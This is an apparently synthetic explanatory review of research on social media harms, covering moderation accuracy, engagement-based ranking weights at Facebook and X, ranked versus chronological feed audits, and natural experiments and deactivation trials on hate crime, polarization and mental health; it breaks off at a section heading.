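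For verbal abuse, though, the answer depends on how bad a comment has to be before it counts. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.1% of active Reddit accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, while Americans guessed about 41%. The 3.1% figure counts a comment only if software expected nine in ten readers to find it severely toxic. If half the readers is enough, the share rises to 33%, much closer to the public's guess. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that most toxic tweets came from the many users who were slightly or moderately toxic. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026), a study of manipulative language among influencers, found that a tenth of the accounts produced half of the flagged posts overall, but that most accounts on X (formerly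 Twitter) used such language.

Banning the worst accounts should work fairly well against organised attacks and links to fake news, which come mainly from a few sources, but poorly against ordinary nastiness, which comes from a great many people. Other users may also think the visible minority of harmful users is typical of the public at large. When Lee and colleagues told people the true Reddit figure, they felt better and thought American morals were declining less.

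### The arithmetic of moderation

Harmful posts are harder for software to delete because they are so rare. Suppose a platform has 1 billion posts a day, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, break the rules. Its detector has 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of the violating posts, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the innocent ones. Each day it would flag 950,000 violating posts and about 10 million innocent ones.

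| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million violating posts | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| 999 million innocent posts | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

The detector misses 50,000 violating posts a day and flags about 10 million innocent ones. Fewer than one in eleven flagged posts breaks the rules. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for nine in ten flags to be correct at the same recall. A stricter threshold would lower the false-alarm rate but also let more violations through.

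Users can get a banned video past a filter by repeatedly uploading altered copies. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who uploads 20 has a 64% chance that at least one does.

Meta does much better than this on wrongful removals. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. But precision doesn't account for posts that Meta missed, and Meta's own reviewers judge the samples used to measure it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter, which still allows up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

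The best outside test comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They took all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and those that called for violence were no more likely to be gone than the rest. No automatic detector, including GPT-5.1, a leading model from 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. Later models may do better, but the human labellers agreed only moderately about what was hateful, which limits how well any software can score.

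The detectors were much better at ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the software scored as most suspicious, so human reviewers could start there. Tonneau and colleagues estimated from a simulation of such a system that Twitter's reported staff could have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, and 7.9% for all eight languages. These are large sums, but a large company could pay them. A platform therefore shouldn't leave the job entirely to a detector of this quality, and the cost doesn't excuse hiring too few people. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, which suggests that a company can look diligent in one language while leaving speakers of another almost unprotected, as Facebook did with Burmese.

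### Echo chambers in a simulated network

Researchers can't rerun the history of Twitter without its ranking software, but they can build a simplified simulation of it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users' ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties on a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

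The users quickly sorted themselves by party. Over five runs, about 92% of follower ties stayed within the same political camp. (The paper gives an index of −0.84, where −1 means every tie is internal and +1 means none is.) The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all the followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their main set-up doesn't quite support this, because it included a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of each user's feed consisted of posts by strangers, and the software favoured those that others had reposted a lot. They removed this ranking only in a separate version, which showed strangers' posts newest first. The partisan sorting persisted there, so the claim about echo chambers holds within the model. But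 the inequality fell sharply, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, so ranking had caused much of the gap. Surprisingly, the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger.

It is also unclear how closely simulated users behave like people. A language model told to play a Republican may act out a caricature of one, and its training text probably included a great deal about echo chambers. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, but they learned from similar text, so they could share the same bias. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network populated by language models and found that toxic users clustered together only half as strongly as they do among humans (0.10 against 0.20 on a standard measure). By contrast, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*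 (2026), whose authors include Meta staff, ran 13,835 simulated users, compared one of its three experiments with a similar study of real people, and found effects in the same direction. But that experiment tested whether users engage with extra news in their feeds, which is simpler to simulate than whom they choose to follow over time.

The simulation is best taken as showing that partisan sorting requires only a few simple mechanisms. It is less informative about people who mean harm, because its users were ordinary partisans who could not threaten, defraud or attack anyone.

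## Why do feeds reward hostility and falsehood?

Connecting people helps hostile users find each other, but ranking largely determines how many others see their posts. Platforms have to select which posts to show. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), people on X write about 400 million posts a day, while a user reads only a few hundred.

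### How a post gets its score

To score a post, the software multiplies the estimated probability of each action, such as a like, a comment or a reshare, by a weight that the company has set for that action. It then adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is the probability of an action and w is its weight. The probabilities are forecasts, which more data can improve. The company chooses the weights, which determine how many likes a comment is worth.

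Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 5. One post is a photo of a friend's garden, and the other insults people who vote for a rival party.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score with weights 1, 15 and 5 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Political insult | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

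The insult scores 0.04 for likes, 0.45 for comments and 0.10 for reshares. Its total of 0.59 is almost twice the photo's. If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would rank first. If likes and reshares had a weight of 1 and comments had a weight above 2.5, the insult would rank first. The formula has no term for hostility, so an abusive comment counts as much as a friendly one. A post that starts an argument therefore scores well even if nobody enjoys the argument.

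Real systems predict more actions but use the same sum. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights that X published in 2023, including 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A predicted reply thus counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026, X published new weights, which cut the weight for a reply to 5.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began rebuilding its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the change would bring friends and family closer and reduce passive watching, which research had linked to lower well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used leaked company documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using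 the site.

Under the new points system, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Users spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

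Publishers and politicians soon noticed that divisive and negative posts did well. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on animals and self-care struggled. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. A Polish party told Facebook's researchers that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

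These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party that becomes more hostile has an incentive to blame software rather than itself. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". The reported memos don't include a figure for how much angrier the average feed became.

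One proposed remedy was for Facebook to stop boosting posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it to other posts if doing so materially reduced interactions. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't settle whether the 2018 change made them worse.

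### The angry emoji

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used the same leak to trace how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook counted each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. It cut this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it reduced the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists had found by 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content, but the company dropped an earlier plan to weight emotions differently.

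Facebook users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each the angry reactions were worth only about 3% as much as the likes. But they mattered on posts that attracted a lot of them. After Facebook cut the weight to zero, company researchers found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Users were also just as active as before, although the company had tolerated this harm for three years to protect engagement. Facebook changed several other weights in the same round, so the change to the angry emoji may not explain all of these results.

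Other parts of the system were badly built. Facebook tried to demote suspect posts by halving their scores, which worked for a typical post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion, so even half their score was enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### What people pass on

The formula favours insults largely because they attract more comments and shares than posts about gardens. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. The study counted the words in each post that referred to the other political side, such as a politician's name or the word "leftist", and adjusted for differences such as how many followers the account had.

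Each additional word about the other political side in a post was associated with about 67% more shares, and this association was stronger for politicians than for news outlets. Each word expressing negative emotion was associated with only about 14% more shares, and words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. Words about the other side also predicted more angry reactions, while words about the author's own side predicted more "love" reactions.

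The study counted mentions, although its title refers to animosity. In one of the most widely shared posts in the sample, a liberal outlet simply reported that Donald Trump had been impeached. Still, the angry and mocking reactions suggest that many of the other posts were hostile. Share counts also can't separate people's tastes from the effect of ranking, because people can share only what they have seen.

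Likes may also teach people to be more hostile. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, with software trained to recognise moral outrage. When the likes and shares that a user got for outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more of it on the next day of tweeting. This effect is small, and was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be wrong to assume that it compounds daily. People in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own views, and responded less to likes. They may have learned how much outrage was normal by watching others.

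To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. In the first, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. The outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. But the task was to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about those rewards in ordinary life. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* provides some evidence from ordinary life. It found signs of learning from rewards in four large sets of real social media data, though it covered posting in general rather than outrage.

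### Does falsehood travel faster?

The best-known evidence that falsehood spreads faster than truth is *The spread of true and false news online*, published in 2018. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral collected about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all spreading claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were also 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

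Novelty is a plausible explanation for why false stories spread more than true ones, though the researchers didn't claim to have proved it. The false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Popular accounts don't explain the difference, since the people who spread false stories had fewer followers, and neither do bots, which sped up true and false stories equally. Engagement-based ranking can't be the main explanation, because Twitter had no ranked feed for most of the period studied.

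But fact-checkers seldom investigate routine true reports, so the comparison is between false rumours and the unusual true stories that somebody thought worth checking. The researchers got similar results from a second set of stories that students had checked, which eases the worry that this selection skewed the findings. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the original data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and found that the false stories' chains were deeper and broader almost entirely because they were larger. False stories caught on with more people but otherwise spread in much the same way as true ones.

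Li and Gao looked for an explanation in X's ranking formula. They collected 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election and labelled those that linked to known news sites by the site's reputation. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, and 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites. Low-credibility posts therefore depended more on quick reactions. A formula that adds up all types of predicted engagement lets many predicted likes make up for a lack of predicted replies.

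The researchers rebuilt X's ranking software in a simulation and tried 2,083 other sets of weights. Nearly three quarters of these favoured low-credibility posts even more than X's own weights did. A different rule, which held back any post unlikely to draw replies or quotes, reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by up to about 8%.

Their own data don't support the assumption in their paper's title. In a sample of 18,884 tweets, those linking to low-credibility sites got on average about a third as many views as those linking to high-credibility ones. This doesn't refute Vosoughi and colleagues, who adjusted for followers, because established news outlets usually have far more of them. But dubious sites were not getting more attention overall. The proposed rule also had little to do with truth, since it would demote tweets making misleading claims slightly less than other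 tweets.

Requiring replies seems an odd remedy after Facebook's experience with comments. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, but many replies are insults. Giving replies more weight could make unreliable news sites less prominent in the feed but quarrels more so, and one adjustment may therefore not reduce both falsehood and hostility.

### Ranked feeds compared with chronological ones

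Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed. For the chronological feed, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

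The study reports differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the chronological feed vary. Social scientists often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
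| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but not its political tweets. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger but left fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People minded insults mainly when their own side was the target, so a feed based on stated preferences could be more pleasant but more one-sided.

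The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged for themselves how angry each author was. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that users overestimate the outrage in posts, especially if they spend a lot of time following politics on social media. But that bias should affect both feeds, and the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the tweets from their text alone.

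For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) audited X in late 2024. They asked 715 Americans about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in participants' feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that X's ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with people's values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

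Replies may be the reason feeds reward hostility and falsehood. Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies slightly opposed their values. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it, because the software treats the reply as a sign of interest. The researchers present this as a possibility still to be tested, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

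*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced volunteers with 1,120 accounts run by language models. Each account played one of 14 characters, with a set age, background and political outlook, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Over 24 days after the 2024 US election, the ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Such accounts are much easier to control than volunteers, but they may not click as people do, and they lack a real user's years of history. All three audits cover the same platform, so they are weak evidence about TikTok or Instagram.

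### How much extreme material do people see?

A feed can be angrier than a chronological one and still contain very little extremism. Even among the election tweets Li and Gao collected, fewer than 1% linked to a low-credibility site, and hateful tweets were rarer still in the one-day sample described earlier. The audits mostly measured everyday partisan anger, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a step towards violence.

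There is only weak evidence for a more serious accusation long made against YouTube, that its recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" from mainstream videos to steadily more extreme ones. As Milli and colleagues note, later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked Americans' browsing and found that most viewing of such channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments. YouTube seems to have supplied these people with videos more than it converted them.

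That conclusion may not hold for earlier years. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" material, and Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020. Averages also reveal little about rare cases. If recommendations had helped to radicalize one viewer in a million, a study of this size would not have detected it. Yet a single attacker can kill many people. The Christchurch gunman, who credited YouTube with influencing him, killed 51.

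### From exposure to effects

The audits compared two feeds from the same account, so angry people following angry accounts can't explain the difference. This makes them good evidence that ranking increased exposure to hostility on Twitter and X. They may underestimate its influence, because ranking can also affect the chronological feed used as the neutral baseline. When the Polish party switched to attacks, its followers would have seen them in a chronological feed too. Over time, that feed also comes to include accounts that people first found through the ranked feed and then followed.

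The effect of this exposure on people is much less certain. Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they asked how each tweet made readers feel about the other side. But people answered immediately after reading, in a survey that repeated the question for one political tweet after another, and the feeling may have been brief. To test for a lasting effect, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and measure their attitudes afterwards. The first large experiment of that kind, on Facebook and Instagram, found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

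## Do people and places with more social media fare worse?

An experiment that alters people's feeds keeps them on the platform, so it can miss harms that come from using the platform at all, such as envy of friends or contact with extremists. To measure those harms, researchers compare people or places that have access to a platform with others that lack access or use it less.

### How a natural experiment works

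Simple comparisons of people or places with more and less social media mislead because the groups may differ in other ways. Students may spend more time online because they are unhappy, and towns with many Facebook users may also have more young men, who commit most violent crime. Researchers therefore look for cases in which access depended on something unrelated to the outcome, such as a broken cable or the order in which a company rolled out its service. They call this a natural experiment because access was assigned roughly as if by lottery.

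Suppose a platform opens at one college but not yet at another. At the first, the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 29%. At the second, it rises from 20% to 22% over the same months. The usual method subtracts the second change from the first:

effect = (29 − 25) − (22 − 20) = 2 percentage points

Permanent differences between the colleges cancel out, and so does anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. But the method assumes that without the platform both colleges would have changed by the same number of points. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly. If depression would have risen by a tenth of its starting level at each college, the first would have reached 27.5% anyway, and the effect would be only 1.5 points. The further apart two groups are at the start, the more the estimate depends on whether we assume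 equal changes in points or in proportion.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became common. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) investigated whether Facebook helped spread the violence. The data, described in a 2019 draft of the paper, cover 3,335 incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two thirds of the incidents were property damage, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

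Müller and Schwarz gauged the national mood toward refugees each week by counting posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They measured local exposure by the share of residents active on that page. When such posts became more frequent, attacks on refugees rose more in places where this share was higher. Bochum and Hannover, for example, differed in this share by about one standard deviation. From a week with few such posts to a week with many, attacks would rise more in the city with the higher share, by an extra amount equal to about 35% of the average attack rate. Support for the AfD at the polls didn't explain the pattern. They also got similar results when they measured ordinary Facebook use by counting fans of Nutella, the chocolate spread.

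Places with many Facebook users could still differ in ways the data missed, so the researchers studied outages. They found 313 cases of a municipality having severe internet trouble in a particular week, and eight Facebook outages across Germany. In both situations, the link between hostile posts and local attacks disappeared. Attacks were about 70% below average during the local outages and 40% below average in the weeks when Facebook failed.

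These drops are large, but the data behind them are thin. Municipalities averaged 0.0067 attacks a week, so the 313 local outages would normally have coincided with about two attacks. The Facebook failures coincided with far more attacks, but they covered only eight weeks. Such failures also usually last hours rather than days, so a 40% fall over the whole week is hard to believe in full. Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis 500 times with randomly chosen outages and got a weaker result in 97% of the runs for local outages and 95% for Facebook failures. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, but the real effect may be much smaller than the estimate.

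*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) supports their findings with a different kind of evidence. It found that a German law requiring large platforms to remove illegal hate speech reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook spreads hostility that already has other causes, and they expressly deny that it causes attacks "out of thin air". But a figure from an early version of their outage study became better known than the study, and it sounds as if Facebook use creates violence on its own. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated a newspaper's summary that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average.

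### VK and hate crime in Russia

Outages show only short-term effects. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) looked for lasting ones by studying VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while at St Petersburg State University, and most of the first users were fellow students, whose friends and relatives at home then joined. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore got a head start in adopting VK. Sending more students a few years earlier or later gave cities no such head start, which suggests that it came from knowing Durov's classmates rather than from a general taste for education or technology.

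The researchers used this accident to estimate VK's effect on hate crimes in 625 cities between 2007 and 2015. Across all the cities they found no consistent effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, which they measured by its 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party. A 10% increase in VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes where Rodina had done best, but had an effect close to zero where it had done worst. The difference was clearest for attacks by several people, as one would expect if VK helped people who already hated foreigners find each other.

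In 2018, the researchers also surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities. To get honest answers, they showed people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the participants got a list with one extra statement, about disliking some ethnicities. From the difference between the two groups' average totals, the researchers estimated that about 38% agreed with the extra statement, though only 33% admitted this when asked directly. They also estimated that 10% more VK users raised the true share by 9.5 percentage points. The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The effect can't hold on a larger scale, because at that rate doubling the number of users would push the share above 100%. The number of Durov's classmates also predicts VK's spread only moderately well, which can distort estimates of this kind.

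### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from one group of colleges to the next before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates it opened at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The paper equates this to depression rising from 25 to 27 in every hundred students, and the effect is about a fifth of the average effect of job loss on mental health.

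Students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at high risk of mental illness suffered most. The effect was also larger for those who lived off campus or had less money. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook made people compare their lives unfavourably with others'. Facebook did not yet have its News Feed, so ranking can't explain the effect, and we can infer little from the result about what a modern feed does.

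Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, takes the study seriously but doubts its main comparison. For privacy reasons, the researchers knew only which of four groups each college belonged to, based on the semester Facebook opened there. The first group included Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study reports. So it is a big assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The estimate loses statistical significance if either the first or the last group is left out, and it falls to 0.059 without the first.

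Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group would lower the estimate even if the effect were real, because those students had used Facebook the longest and may have been more vulnerable. They had also compared students at the same college with different lengths of exposure, which avoids Eckles's objection, though Eckles thinks this approach has other problems. Eckles used to work for Facebook and Twitter, but the criticism is based on tables that Braghieri and colleagues published. The study makes it fairly likely that early Facebook harmed some students, but not that it harmed them by the amount reported.

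### Paying people to leave

A randomized experiment doesn't need to assume parallel trends. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) recruited 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a random selection of them to stop using Facebook for about a month. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) repeated the idea with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta's researchers helped run the second trial, but the company could not block publication. About a quarter of the participants got $150 for staying away for the six weeks before the vote. The rest got $25 for staying away for one week, so the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks.

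The table gives the effects of leaving Facebook in standard deviations.

| | About a month, 2018 | Six weeks, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Polarization on political issues | −0.10 | Close to zero |

Leaving Facebook made people less informed about the news in both years. In 2020, it also made them slightly less likely to believe some false stories, such as one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but their overall score for telling true claims from false ones did not improve significantly. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites a 2016 survey that likewise found no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs. People who left either platform in 2020 posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, but were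 just as likely to vote.

The estimated 0.03 standard deviation reduction in affective polarization is small, but affective polarization in the United States has grown by only about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so five weeks without Facebook may have undone about 18 months of growth. The result would have been statistically significant had it been the only one tested, but it was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes examined. The true effect could be zero or twice the estimate.

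People who left Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better. Using the same trial, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. With an effect of 0.060, a randomly chosen person who left Facebook for six weeks would be happier than one who left for one week about 51.7% of the time, against 50% if leaving had no effect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a trial during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its results with earlier ones and found an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations. It found no effect on polarization.

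These trials are limited because they test only what happens when individual volunteers leave a platform. Facebook invited 10.6 million people to the 2020 trial, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the sample. People who feel they can't go a month without Instagram are unlikely to accept $150 to give it up. Participants' friends also stayed on the platform, as did the politicians and newspapers that adapt to it. If Facebook makes politics nastier for everybody, a person who leaves for five weeks is still exposed to that. The college study could capture such effects because whole campuses joined at about the same time.

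### Bosnia and Cyprus

The effect of leaving a platform depends on what people do with the time instead. Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran a trial with 556 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. Half were to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when arguments about the war intensify. Those who left ended the week with worse opinions of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The researchers had expected a break from the arguments to improve people's opinions.

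The harm was concentrated in towns where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization* quotes a likely explanation from Joshua Tucker, who worked on the study. Participants most often said they had spent the extra time with friends and family, who in such towns would mostly share their ethnicity. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they encountered people of other ethnicities.

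The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the result, so it needed a new test. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the trial in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and found no overall effect on opinions of the other group. Among the people who took part in 2021, the effect again depended on how ethnically mixed their offline contacts were. The two trials are evidence against the claim that time on Facebook necessarily worsens ethnic relations, though they don't show that it generally improves them.

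### The dispute over teenagers

The mental health of young Americans has worsened. Braghieri and colleagues cite a national survey in which the number of people aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge blame social media for much of the decline among teenagers. They point out that the decline began as most teenagers were getting smartphones and social media accounts, and that girls, who use social media more heavily, fared worse than boys.

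Sceptics reply that many other things changed in those years. Eckles complains that much of the evidence consists of charts with a vertical line marking the arrival of some technology, or of surveys that can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more social media. Even the correlations are often weak. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

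Twenge and Haidt object that this lumps television together with Instagram, and boys with girls. Haidt also argues that social media harms teenagers as a group. A girl who quits alone may feel worse because her friends still arrange their lives online, even if they would all be happier if everyone quit. If so, surveys of individuals and trials that pay individuals to leave would not detect the main harm. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

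The college study is the best evidence for Haidt's view because it measures what happens when a whole community joins. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would be a great deal of suffering, but even setting aside Eckles's objections, other causes would account for about three quarters of the increase. In the 2020 trial, an exploratory analysis of participants' emotional state suggested that women under 25 accounted for the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for the benefit of leaving Facebook.

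None of these participants was a child, and the college students of 2004 used a website without a feed, mostly on computers. On this evidence, social media probably makes some vulnerable teenagers worse off, but nobody has come close to showing that it caused most of the decline. Laws that set a minimum age for social media accounts may eventually provide a better test, because they remove whole groups of friends at once.

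### What an average leaves out

In Germany and Russia, the damage was greatest where hostility was already strong, and at the colleges it was greatest among students already at risk. The same platform can therefore be nearly harmless in one town and dangerous in another. This may be why IGCC's *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, drawing on research in Myanmar, attributes intolerance to many causes. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will find a difference by luck. The Russian result is less likely to be a chance finding than the Bosnian one, because the researchers derived it from a theory about like-minded people meeting.

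When effects vary this much, an average can hide serious harm. A mean rise of 0.085 standard deviations in poor mental health could mean that every student got slightly worse, or that 95% of students didn't change and the other 5% got worse by a severe 1.7 standard deviations. If the platform also helps some people, their gains offset part of the harm and make the average even smaller.

A slight worsening in everyone's mental health matters most at the severe end. Suppose that mental health follows a bell curve and that 1% of a college's students are ill enough to need urgent care. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, that share rises to about 1.25%. The college would have a quarter more students needing urgent care, even though most students would notice no change.

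Trials are even less able to detect rare violence. If Facebook caused one additional serious assault a year for every 100,000 users, that would mean 10,000 assaults a year among a billion people. About 5,400 participants in the 2020 trial left Facebook for the full six weeks, five weeks longer than the comparison group. At that rate, their extra time away would have prevented an average of 0.005 assaults.

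## What happens to people when their feed is changed?

Someone who leaves a platform loses the friends, groups and adverts along with the feed. To find out what the feed itself does, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only which posts they see. Between 2020 and 2025, several teams did this with tens of thousands of volunteers. Some found no effect on political attitudes, and others found small effects.

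### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

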